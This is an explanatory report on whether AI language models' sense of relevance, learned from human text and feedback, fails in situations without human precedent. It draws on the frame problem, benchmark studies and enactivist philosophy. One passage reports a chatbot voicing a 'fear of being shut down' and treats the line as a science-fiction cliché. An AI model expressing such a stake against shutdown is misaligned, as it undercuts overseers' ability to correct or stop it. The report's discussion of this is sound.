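# Whether AI's borrowed sense of relevance fails where human precedent runs out

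## Relevance, stakes and what it means to borrow them

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how it is likely to continue. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on them, and people use those assistants to write software, answer questions and do research. All such work depends on relevance, which is the bearing that a fact, an option or a question has on what someone is trying to do or ought to care about. A mechanic listening to an engine ignores nearly everything she could attend to. Language models are similarly selective, and they get this selectivity largely from people, through human writing, human ratings of their answers and the wording of users' requests. In this report, "borrowed relevance" refers to selectivity acquired in this way. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether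 it fails in situations that no human has faced. The disagreement goes back to a puzzle AI researchers encountered in the 1960s.

### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, pioneers of logic-based AI, described the frame problem in 1969. Their version concerned how to record what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a household robot represents the world as sentences in formal logic and has two rules: painting a thing gives it a new colour, and moving a thing gives it a new position. Someone paints a tea-cup blue, and the robot then moves it to the table. The robot can conclude from its rules that the cup is on the table, but not that it is still blue, because the rules don't say that moving a cup leaves its colour unchanged. The programmer can add a sentence that says so, called a "frame axiom". But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a domain with M actions and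 N properties needs almost M × N such axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is close to 100,000 axioms.

Logicians instead wanted one default rule, that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Under the default rule, learning that the robot dropped the cup into a pot of paint must remove the conclusion that the cup's color is unchanged. Researchers spent years devising logics that allow this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as now more or less solved.

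Philosophers found a difficulty behind it that is still open. If there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too when the robot takes the cup out of the cupboard. The robot's record of where the spoon is becomes false, while its records of the date, the room temperature and the teapot remain true. Rechecking every record is hopeless for anything that knows as much as a person. If the robot updates only the records of things named in its goal, it misses the spoon. It should check whatever is relevant, but what is relevant depends on the job. The useful consequence of moving the cup is that the robot can now fill it, if the robot is making tea, or that a patch of shelf is now bare, if it is cleaning the cupboard.

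Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates this with a fable about a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. When the bomb explodes, this robot is still working out how many times the wagon's wheels will turn. A third robot sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant, and it is still outside the door listing things to ignore when the bomb goes off. Dennett argues that a working system has to ignore most of what it knows without examining it first. Better knowledge would not help by itself, because a robot that had the correct probability of every effect of every action would still have to find the one entry about the bomb staying on the wagon.

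Wheeler (2008) explains in *Cognition in Context* why rules of thumb only postpone the problem of judging relevance. A rule that picks out the facts that matter for making tea is useful once the system has recognised that tea is being made. But choosing that rule from a store of rules is itself a judgment of relevance, which seems to require another rule. Wheeler also divides the problem in two. A system has to act fluently within a context, and it has to cope with new contexts that keep arriving and that nobody can list beforehand. Much early AI avoided both difficulties by working in closed worlds whose contexts the designer had already listed.

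Dennett had already examined programs that tried to apply such a list to ordinary life. Marvin Minsky's "frames" and Roger Schank's "scripts" were stereotyped scenarios, each specifying what usually matters in a situation of its type. The programs did well when events fit the stereotype. When events didn't fit, Dennett observed, the programs could not recover gracefully and behaved like insects in the grip of an instinct. He granted that people also rely on stereotypes, but they have a deeper understanding to fall back on. Scripts were human precedent that programmers had written down by hand, and the worry about language models descends from Dennett's worry about scripts, on a vastly larger scale.

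### How a language model comes to track relevance

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes a bare language model as a mathematical model of which words tend to follow which in an enormous body of human text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit that text. The people who wrote the text had already chosen what to include. Someone telling a story about fetching a cup, for example, mentions the spoon if it clatters to the floor but leaves out the room temperature. A program that becomes good at predicting the next sentence therefore becomes good at predicting what people find worth mentioning, even though nobody gives it rules about cups and spoons.

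A comparison of two models in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* shows what this stage contributes and what it leaves out. Given the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3, a model trained for prediction, continued with similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable guess about text, since such a line might well appear in a list of exercises, and the added items are all about science and mostly for six-year-olds. GPT-3 had tracked what was relevant to that sort of document but missed what the user wanted. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made the same distinction between predicting the next word and carrying out a user's task safely and well in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

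Size alone does not close that gap. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, quotes the raw continuation from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a much larger prediction-only model, to a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly names George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

Human preference is the next contribution. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how InstructGPT, the other model in OpenAI's comparison, was trained. People wrote examples of good answers, the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, and people then ranked several of the model's outputs. In the standard recipe that Lambert describes, such rankings train a reward model, a second program that predicts which answer people would prefer, and further training pushes the language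 model toward answers that score well. InstructGPT's reply to the same prompt starts "People went to the moon". It learned its facts about the Moon in the prediction stage, but it learned to respond to a request with an answer, rather than with more requests, from the people who wrote and ranked answers.

The rest of the model's sense of relevance comes from the request. The phrases "6 year old" and "a few sentences" rule out orbital mechanics and the politics of the Cold War. If the request specified an aerospace engineer instead of a child, different facts would become relevant, although nothing inside the model would have changed.

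Lambert also describes a newer kind of training in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. People still choose the problems and the check, but the model can discover by trial and error which steps lead to a correct answer. To that extent, it no longer borrows its sense of what helps entirely from people.

In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs look to human language, rather than to any likeness between models and minds, to explain why so much relevance is available in text. People speak and write in the course of living, and their words form patterns that carry traces of what they were doing and what concerned them. The paper compares language to a glove shaped by the fingers inside it. Each speaker puts a living hand into the glove, while a language model moves the glove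 with no hand in it. The paper also compares producing text to making a collage, since people and models both assemble new texts from existing pieces, though models do so by statistics alone.

Durt and colleagues grant that in many situations models "seem to know which facts are relevant", and they expected this capacity to keep improving, but they deny that it takes understanding. The drawback, they say, is that models repeat what is common in the training text and so tend toward cliché. On their account, recombining patterns can yield inventions as easily as falsehoods, so the fact that models recombine does not by itself settle what happens when the patterns run out.

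Borrowing a sense of relevance also doesn't guarantee a faithful copy. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarise the same documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, assuming that a model keeps what it treats as most important in the shortest summary. The models ranked information in a stable order. For clinical trials, they included the study's focus and the condition being treated even at ten words, but mentioned statistical significance mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Frequency in the documents did not explain this order. Only about a quarter of the documents reported adverse effects, but the models consistently included that information when it was there. When 18 experts rated the importance of the same kinds of information, however, their ratings matched the models' behaviour only weakly. The size of the mismatch is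 uncertain because the models date from 2024 or earlier and people's ratings may differ from what they would put in a summary themselves.

### What matters to a system and what it can track

A system's stakes are what it stands to gain or lose from how things turn out. Living things have basic stakes because an organism stops existing unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. This condition is called precariousness, and present language models do not seem to share it. LaMDA, a Google chatbot, once produced a line about "a very deep fear of being shut down". Durt and colleagues read it as a science fiction cliché and point out that a machine can break or shut down permanently but cannot literally die. Shanahan likewise finds no communicative intent in a simple question-answering system, because it does not understand that a person is asking or what that person wants to know.

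Even if nothing matters to a language model, it may still be able to tell what matters. A laboratory technician may pick out the symptom that counts in a feverish infant she will never meet, while the infant, who has everything at stake, has no idea which one it is. Dennett's first robot had only to fend for itself, and its own energy supply was at stake, but it still brought the bomb out with the battery.

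A defender of stakes will reply that things matter to the technician in her own life, and that she could not have learned her trade if nothing did. That may be true, but the claim that one ability depends on the other needs an argument. From here on, the question is whether a system can tell what matters, and whether anything matters to the system is relevant only as a possible explanation of why it can or cannot.

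### Why unprecedented cases are the test

Everyday cases are poor evidence either way. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tested 13 models on the frame problem with a route-planning task. Each model was given ten facts about a city, including a café, flowering mimosas and an apartment building close to collapse, and had to decide which were relevant to getting to the library. Several commercial models scored high, but the prompt had already narrowed the world to ten facts, which is the hard part of the frame problem.

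A question that spread online in February 2026 asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. It left unstated the decisive fact that the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that the four assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that online discussion soon turned to the frame problem. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) found that only five models answered "drive" ten times out of ten. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose "drive". People have stakes if anything does, yet more than a quarter of this group answered wrongly, so a mistake of this kind cannot by itself show that stakes are missing.

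Such a failure need not mean the model lacks the relevant knowledge either. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 tasks that hide an impossible premise under distracting numbers. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, on items chosen because they had fooled a strong model. In many cases where a model noticed the problem but went along anyway, it could state the relevant common sense once the researchers removed the surrounding task.

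Correct answers are ambiguous too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because "drive" is its safe answer to every such question. Changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash helps distinguish the two, because walking is then the right answer. They built 100 such pairs and scored each model on how often it chose the more demanding action when the hidden constraint applied, minus how often it did so when the constraint was removed. A perfect score is 1, and a model that ignores the constraint gets 0. Human raters scored 0.87, which is somewhat inflated because their ratings were also used to select the items. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88 and Llama 4 Scout 0.41. Claude Opus 4.6 was right practically every time the constraint applied, but it also chose the demanding action in 18%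 of trials where there was no reason to.

Even a perfect score on such pairs would leave the larger question open. A system that had learned how people write about cars and a system that wanted its own car clean would both drive to the car wash, and both would walk there for a gift card. They behave alike where precedent exists because people who cared about the outcome have already recorded what matters. The two systems can behave differently only in cases whose important features no one has yet identified. Situations can lack precedent in more than one way, and a system might handle one kind of novelty but fail at another.

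There are three competing views of what happens when human precedent runs out. The first, which runs from Hubert Dreyfus through John Haugeland to the enactive school in cognitive science, holds that only a system with stakes of its own can then tell what matters. The second holds that unfamiliar situations consist of familiar parts, so recombining what people have already learned to notice is enough. The third holds that a system can find what precedent does not supply through search or through artificial curiosity, in which the system is rewarded for novelty, surprise or learning rather than for reaching an outside goal.

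## Three ways a situation can lack precedent

A situation can lack precedent because it is a novel instance, a new case of a familiar kind that people can judge by familiar standards. Every patient is new to medicine in some respect, but doctors usually know what to look for. A chemist who measures the melting point of a compound she has just made is also dealing with a novel instance, as are chess players in almost every game, once they reach a position that nobody has played before.

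A novel domain is a field whose objects and regularities people have no record of, though they know what they want from it. When physicists first studied radioactivity, for example, they wanted to explain it, but nobody could tell them which properties of a sample would matter. The first people to play a newly invented game know from its rules what counts as winning, but not which positions are strong. The manager of the first warehouse to use a new type of robot still has to get parcels out on time, but doesn't know which small faults precede a breakdown.

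A situation calls for a novel standard when someone has to find or revise the measure of importance itself. Mathematicians would face this if proofs became so easy to produce that proving a hard theorem no longer mattered much. A game designer whose players win by stalling has to decide what kind of play should win. A helpline that has always judged its staff by how quickly they finish calls may find that the quickest calls don't help callers, and then it has to work out what makes a call good.

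### The difference in symbols

Let x be the situation, described by a list of features that includes the option the agent takes. Let P(y|x) be the probability of outcome y in that situation, and let u(y) be how much that outcome matters. The expected importance of an option is the sum of P(y|x) × u(y) over all outcomes, and a fact is relevant if learning it could change which option is best. A novel instance has new values for the same features. A novel domain changes the list of features to include things nobody had recorded or had words for, so the agent has to learn P(y|x) again. A novel standard changes u, which can happen even if the agent predicts every outcome correctly.

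Decision theorists call changes to the list "awareness growth". In Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat first considers only whether the rent will rise. Then she realises that the landlord might sell, which adds a possibility, and that interest rates might go up, which splits the possibilities she already had. Some awareness growth combines old concepts, as the idea of a global greenhouse effect did, while some needs a wholly new concept, such as that of the electron, which people lacked before the late 19th century. The electron is harder to explain than the greenhouse effect for anyone who thinks recombining old concepts is enough.

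Steele and Stefánsson take the tenant's goals as given. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, object that standard decision theory always treats values as fixed, even though it treats facts as uncertain. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until each thinks harder about why they want it. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can get what they want. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agent should expect to gain from stopping to refine its values. Refinement of this kind is a mild change in u, however, since the arborist only makes an existing commitment more precise.

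### Covariate shift and concept shift

Machine learning researchers have names for two ways new data can differ from training data. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the link between input and answer stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons, where a cat is still a cat. In concept shift, the link itself changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) tests whether a network with something to lose copes better with such changes. It gives the example of the start of a pandemic, when people who had been a good audience for travel advertisements were suddenly a better one for home furnishings.

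The standard correction for covariate shift gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the new data. If cartoons make up 1% of the training pictures and 50% of the pictures in use, each training cartoon gets a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50. If the training set contains no cartoons, the formula divides by zero, so the correction can help when precedent is scarce but not when it is missing entirely.

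*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and the system needs further learning to catch up. Concept shift is also hard to measure. The usual measure compares the old link between input and answer with the new one. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found that it can take any value for inputs that could never have occurred in the old data, because those inputs have no old link. They fix this by pairing each new input with similar old ones and comparing the answers. Their method needs answers from the new domain and a measure of similarity between inputs, and choosing that measure requires judging which differences matter.

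Covariate shift corresponds roughly to novel instances, and concept shift, a change in P(y|x), to one part of a novel domain. Neither covers the case where x needs features that nobody thought to record, and neither covers a change in u. The gap for u is easy to miss because the textbook counts a change in what passes for fashionable as concept shift. That is right for a program that predicts which clothes people will call fashionable, because its task is the same and only the correct answers have changed. The novel standard is a problem for whoever has to decide what should count as fashionable.

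### One anomaly, three kinds of novelty

Suppose a laboratory tests alloys for ships' hulls. Technicians weigh each sample before and after a month in salt water and rank the alloys by how little mass they lose. Here x is the alloy's composition plus the temperature and saltiness of the water, y is the mass lost, and u falls as y rises. One day a sample comes out heavier than it went in.

At first this is a novel instance. Nobody has seen this reading for this alloy, but laboratory technicians know what to do with an odd reading. They recalibrate the balance, rinse off any salt crystals and check that nobody has swapped the labels. A language model could suggest all of these steps from what people have written about other odd readings.

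The laboratory's checks confirm the gain, but it occurs only in tanks near the window. The alloy absorbs something from the water in sunlight. The laboratory never recorded light, so it cannot use its years of data to learn what governs the effect. It is now in a novel domain. It still wants hulls that last, but it has to find out which features to record and how the outcome depends on them.

Then the technicians identify the absorbed substance as a pollutant. The old ranking happens to put this alloy first, because its loss is negative. But someone has to decide whether a field that values alloys for staying the same should now value some changes, and how much clean water would justify a shorter life for the hull. More readings from the tanks would not settle this, because the question is about u. A sceptic could reply that people already value clean water, so the laboratory is only applying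 an old standard in a new place. The competing views disagree, among other things, about how many apparent changes of standard can be explained away like this.

A novel domain can also make a standard unusable even when everyone wants to keep it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case its goal no longer refers to anything. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, cites the disappearance of the ether from physics as an example of concepts breaking down. He and Rebecca Gorman use the term "value splintering" for cases where such a breakdown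 makes a goal invalid.

De Blanc proposes matching each state in the new picture with the states it most resembles in the old one, and valuing it accordingly. In his test, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then learns that there are five. A simple search matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent still aimed for the right-hand end. However, the two corridors are nearly identical, and the old values would give less guidance in a new picture that resembled the old one less. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

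### Why lack of precedent is hard to establish

Almost any case resembles an earlier one but is new in some detail. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) asks whether a missile that flies 51 km is novel to a system whose model of the world gives missiles a maximum range of 50 km. Strictly it is, but the difference probably doesn't change what the system should do. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) counts a state of the world as novel for an agent when its distance from everything in the agent's experience exceeds a threshold. Whether a state counts as novel therefore depends on the threshold and the distance measure. The framework also allows for changes in the world that the agent cannot perceive, and for a familiar world that produces an unfamiliar observation.

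Experts' sense of what is new can also mislead. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests that should have been out of distribution (unlike the training data). In one group of tests, models predicted the energies of materials containing a chemical element after every material with that element had been removed from the training data. One neural network scored above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, on 85% of these tests. Most of the supposedly new materials lay in regions that the training data covered well, because the models could place the missing element by its similarity to others. Most of these elements were therefore novel instances for the models, although a chemist would have called them all "unseen". Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were exceptions. On the hard tests, more data or longer training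 barely helped and sometimes made the results worse.

The main difficulty with language models is the size of the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", passages that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. These are lower bounds because they searched only 1% of the text from the main stage of training. The best single standard filter would have removed 6.5% of the duplicates.

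To test whether duplicates in the training data affect a model's scores, the researchers also trained models on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions. Scores on the other half rose by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on related benchmarks mostly did not change. A model can thus improve on questions it has never seen in any form by learning what that family of questions is like. Good results on unseen questions from a familiar benchmark are evidence only about novel instances, not about more demanding kinds of novelty.

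### How researchers control for precedent

The most direct control is a time cut-off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model, TypewriterLM, on English text from 1700 to 1913. They stripped out library stamps and modern editors' notes, and they restricted the answers in its instruction training to words from the old documents, because a modern model's answers would have carried modern ideas. Some later knowledge still got through, and one version gave correct information on 0.6% of the 1,168 later events they asked about. They traced leaks about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to long-running serials catalogued under the year they began. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes several similar projects, including ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers can use such a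 series to compare a model from just before a discovery with one from just after.

In principle, a cut-off can test all three kinds of novelty, since we know from history which new domains opened up and which standards changed. But the models are weak. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on a set of hard school science questions, little better than guessing among four answers, while a smaller modern model scored 51.6%. If such a model fails to identify an anomaly of 1912 as important, it may be because the model is so poor at physics.

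Other researchers write new problems and keep them unpublished until the test. This rules out copies, though somebody may have solved an equivalent problem worded differently. Also, if the person who wrote the problem already knows the answer, at least one human has worked out what was relevant, so the problem still has a human precedent.

Invented environments avoid this, because the experimenter can change the world and know exactly what changed. *NovGrid* (2022) is a grid world in which a door that used to open with one key can suddenly need another, a simple example of concept shift. *NovPhy* (2023) does something similar with simulated physics, using a scheme from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The scheme sorts novelty into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. It classifies what has changed in the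 world, whereas the distinction between instance, domain and standard concerns what the system has to work out. A new object is a novel instance if it behaves like the old ones and may open a novel domain if it doesn't. Because the experimenter also decides what counts as success, these environments are poor tests of whether a system can find a new standard.

### What each view predicts

Few defenders of the three views have stated their predictions in these terms, so the table reconstructs them.

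| | Only stakes will do | Recombination is enough | Search or curiosity is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel instance | Borrowed relevance mostly works, with odd lapses | Works | Works, with little need for search |
| Novel domain | Fails in open situations; may work where rules and goal are fixed | Works as far as the domain has familiar parts | Works if the system can try things and learn from the results |
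| Novel standard | Fails; the system keeps applying an old standard | Works by applying wider human values already on record | Search fails without a score; curiosity may supply one |

Success with novel instances barely helps distinguish the views. Success in a novel domain helps more, but how much depends on the domain. A program that finds unknown strategies in a board game has a fixed set of moves and a clear result at the end of every game, and someone who believes stakes are necessary can accept that search works under those conditions. The laboratory with the heavy alloy had neither. Nobody had told the people there that light belonged in x, and no score would have shown them that they were getting closer to the answer. If a system without stakes regularly identified the window as relevant in cases where no one had written about such windows, that would be strong evidence against the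 first view.

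## The case that only a system with something to lose can tell what matters

The oldest of the three views is that a system needs stakes of its own to tell what matters once precedent runs out. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, give the fullest recent statement of it. Most people who hold the view would accept something like these steps:

1. What is relevant in a situation depends on a system's goals and on how the situation helps or hinders them.
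2. A system has goals of its own only if it has to keep itself going, because only then are some outcomes good or bad for it.
3. Machines do not have to keep themselves going, and their goals come from the people who build and use them.
4. So a machine's sense of relevance reaches no further than what people put into it.

The conclusion does not follow from the first three steps alone. A courier who had no say in where a parcel goes can still find a way around a flooded road that the sender didn't know about. The argument also needs the premise that a system cannot work out what is relevant to a goal in unforeseen circumstances unless it has goals of its own. The argument's defenders differ mainly in how they support that premise.

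### Dreyfus and Haugeland on caring

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, drew on Martin Heidegger, who held that people notice what is important directly, without first perceiving neutral objects and then working out which ones matter. A carpenter at work notices that the hammer is too heavy or that a nail is going in crooked, and hardly notices anything else. Some AI researchers came to agree and tried to build systems that worked this way. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian* (2007), by Dreyfus, argues that they did not succeed. Rodney Brooks's robots at MIT got about without an internal map by reacting directly to their surroundings, but they reacted only to features their designers had chosen. Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a video game by tracking things according to their role,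 such as whichever bee was chasing it. Dreyfus objected that its programmers, too, had already decided which roles mattered.

Dreyfus found a better model in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on smell in rabbits. When a hungry rabbit sniffs a carrot and then eats it, the connections between the brain cells active at that moment strengthen. Later, a faint whiff sets off a characteristic pattern of activity across the whole smell region. Freeman found that this pattern changed when the reward changed, even though the chemical was the same. On this account, the rabbit never records a smell neutrally and then attaches importance to it. But Dreyfus did not think engineers could simply copy the mechanism. To respond to what matters to people, a machine would need a model of a body very like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background, and he saw no prospect of anyone writing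 one.

Dreyfus did not consider that training on text might be another way for a machine to learn what matters to people. A language model can learn a good deal about what matters to a hungry person from what hungry people have written. His argument still has force where the written record runs out. A rabbit's brain changes as soon as a smell starts to lead to a reward, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that a model takes into account everything earlier in a conversation, but that nothing of it remains once someone deletes the conversation.

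John Haugeland, a philosopher influenced by Heidegger and Dreyfus, wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". The essay shows how much of a situation readers need to grasp to understand one sentence. For example, some boys put away their guns and run out to the car. The guns are toys if their father has just come home and interrupted a game of cowboys, but real if the police have just interrupted a robbery. Current language models can tell such cases apart, so this kind of example no longer separates people from machines. Haugeland's deeper claim was that some understanding depends on having a life of one's own that can go well or badly.

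Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, rereads the essay in light of language models. Lemelin takes giving a damn to consist of both care, in Heidegger's sense of what opens up a world in which things can matter, and the capacity to take responsibility. Lemelin treats both as necessary for any understanding at all, and contrasts this "transformative" approach with "additive" ones, on which an engineer could add caring to a system that already understands a certain amount. On the transformative view, a system that does not care has no partial understanding to build on, however much its answers resemble ours.

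Responsibility bears more directly than care on unprecedented cases. In later essays, collected in *Having Thought* (1998), Haugeland argued that scientists must refuse to tolerate results that their theory rules out. They check the instruments, then the theory, and may eventually have to give up a whole way of working. In the laboratory with the heavy alloy, a technician who did not care whether the measurements made sense could record the odd weight and investigate no further. Haugeland's account explains why someone keeps at a problem better than it explains how she picks one. Any laboratory produces far more odd readings than its staff can chase, and a person who cared equally about all of them would be as stuck as Dennett's third robot.

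### Precariousness from Jonas to Di Paolo

Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger's, looked for the source of caring in metabolism. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he compared organisms with machines that steer by feedback, such as a torpedo that homes in on a ship. A torpedo still exists when it is switched off, but an organism that stops exchanging matter with its surroundings soon ceases to exist. Jonas concluded that the torpedo's target is a goal of the people who built it, while food is a goal of the organism itself.

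Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, belongs to the enactive school, which holds that living things make sense of their surroundings by acting in them. He argued that self-maintenance alone is not enough to give a system goals. Self-production either continues or stops, and that doesn't make one situation worse than another for a system that is still alive. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) he therefore added "adaptivity", an organism's ability to register that it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and to change course before it reaches them. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has a simple form of this ability, and the sugar counts as food only because the bacterium would otherwise run down.

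Birhane and McGann (2024) apply these ideas to language models. They argue that embodiment, participation and precariousness are part of human language, that language models lack all three, and that present designs probably could not have them. They also deny that a language is a complete thing that a dataset could fully capture. If they are right about the data, text leaves out part of what guides people, and an AI's borrowed sense of relevance should have gaps even where there is human precedent.

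Anyone who thinks a system must be precarious to tell what matters would say that giving a machine a body is not enough. Heylighen observes that a robot is mostly hard, inert material and needs only electricity as input, whereas an organism must constantly renew its own parts. Researchers have tried adding weaker kinds of vulnerability to machines, but whether this helps is a separate, experimental question.

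Precariousness gives an organism a standard of success but no knowledge of what affects that success, as with the feverish infant. Jaeger and colleagues describe the bacterium's responses as habits that evolved through trial and error over countless generations, and note that outside the laboratory a sugar gradient does not always lead to food. Heylighen similarly describes taste as a stand-in for natural selection. An animal spits out a bitter berry because its ancestors' rivals died from eating such berries. The same animal may well eat a sweet but poisonous fruit, even though it has its life to lose.

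An organism's sense of what matters is therefore also largely borrowed, in its case from its ancestors, and it fails in some cases their history did not cover. Defenders of stakes can reply that the goal is still the organism's own and that more complex animals revise their expectations as they go. The second reply is more useful here, but if it is right, the animals succeed by learning, and machines can learn too. The defenders would need to show that having something to lose makes this learning possible, or at least improves it.

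### Large worlds, small worlds and uses that nobody can list

Jaeger and colleagues try to supply the missing premise by arguing that no algorithm can fully do what organisms do when they find something relevant. They take the terms "small world" and "large world" from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem is well defined. They argue that an algorithm operates in a small world by definition, because someone has fixed its symbols and operations beforehand. Organisms live in a large world, where clues are scarce and ambiguous and the features that might matter have no definite limit. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined one. They call this "relevance realization", a term from earlier work by the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, a co-author of the paper.

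Relevance depends on both the organism and its surroundings. A single-celled paramecium and a porpoise both live in water. The paramecium has to drill through it as if through syrup, while the porpoise has to deal with flow and hardly notices the water's thickness, so neither could use the other's list of important features.

The paper proposes a mechanism called "opponent processing", in which an organism keeps shifting its effort between competing strategies according to how things are going. A bacterium that meets food and poison in the same patch of water has tendencies both to approach and to avoid, and no fixed ranking of the two would serve it everywhere. Larger animals face the same kind of trade-off between exploring and using what they already know, or between concentrating on one thing and spreading their attention. Each action also changes the organism's "affordances", the opportunities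 and obstacles its surroundings offer. An open door is an affordance for someone who wants to leave. New affordances can suggest new goals, and new goals turn other parts of the surroundings into affordances. The paper argues that because goals, actions and affordances keep reshaping one another, nobody could list all the possibilities in advance.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude from this that no formal system can capture relevance realization completely. They argue that relevant things have no property in common, just as no single trait makes an animal fit in every environment. They also describe a regress like the one Wheeler found in rules of thumb, and extend it to optimisation. Their argument draws as well on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that the parts of an organism produce one another in a closed loop that no computation can fully reproduce. They compare their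 conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They grant that programs can mimic relevance realization, but hold that programs always miss a "semantic residue".

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), by Andrea Roli, Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, makes a related argument about the uses of objects. Kauffman's long-standing example is the screwdriver. Besides turning screws, it can open a paint tin, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. These uses have no natural order, no rule generates them all, and knowing one does not let anyone deduce the next. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman conclude that algorithms cannot deal with new affordances as organisms do, and that AI of the present kind cannot reach general intelligence.

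Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies this to language models. Jaeger argues that a person can look at a problem in a different way, but a program has only one frame, made up of its instructions, its data and the computing environment people gave it. Jaeger lists seven ingredients of general intelligence and thinks algorithms can handle only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning, not common sense, ambiguity, choosing goals or forming new representations. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

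### Relevant to a task or relevant for oneself

Jaeger and colleagues write that a system with no wants "cannot realize what is relevant for you", where "you" means the system. This is nearly true by definition, because if nothing is good or bad for a system, nothing can be relevant to its own good. But much human work consists of finding what is relevant to someone else's good, as the technician does for the feverish infant.

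A research system built on Vervaeke's theory shows that a goal from outside can be enough for some of this work. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) describes R3Con, a program that answers questions from collections of documents too large for a language model to read at once. The model first writes a note on what each document contributes to the question. It then rereads every document alongside its notes on the others, because information in one document can make a detail in another relevant. It uses the notes to choose a structure for the information, such as a table or a graph, and then works out an answer.

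One test asked how many people Dracula kills in Bram Stoker's novel on his voyage to England and while there. A newspaper cutting in the novel describes a corpse lashed to a ship's helm. The corpse seems unrelated to Dracula until one reads the captain's log, in which the captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel. R3Con identified the body as the captain's on its second reading. It found all 13 victims, which none of nine rival systems did. On two established tests of reasoning across many documents, it beat the best rival by 19.88 and 8.42 percentage points. The model may have seen *Dracula* in training, but most of the rivals ran on the same model, so prior exposure to the novel cannot explain the difference.

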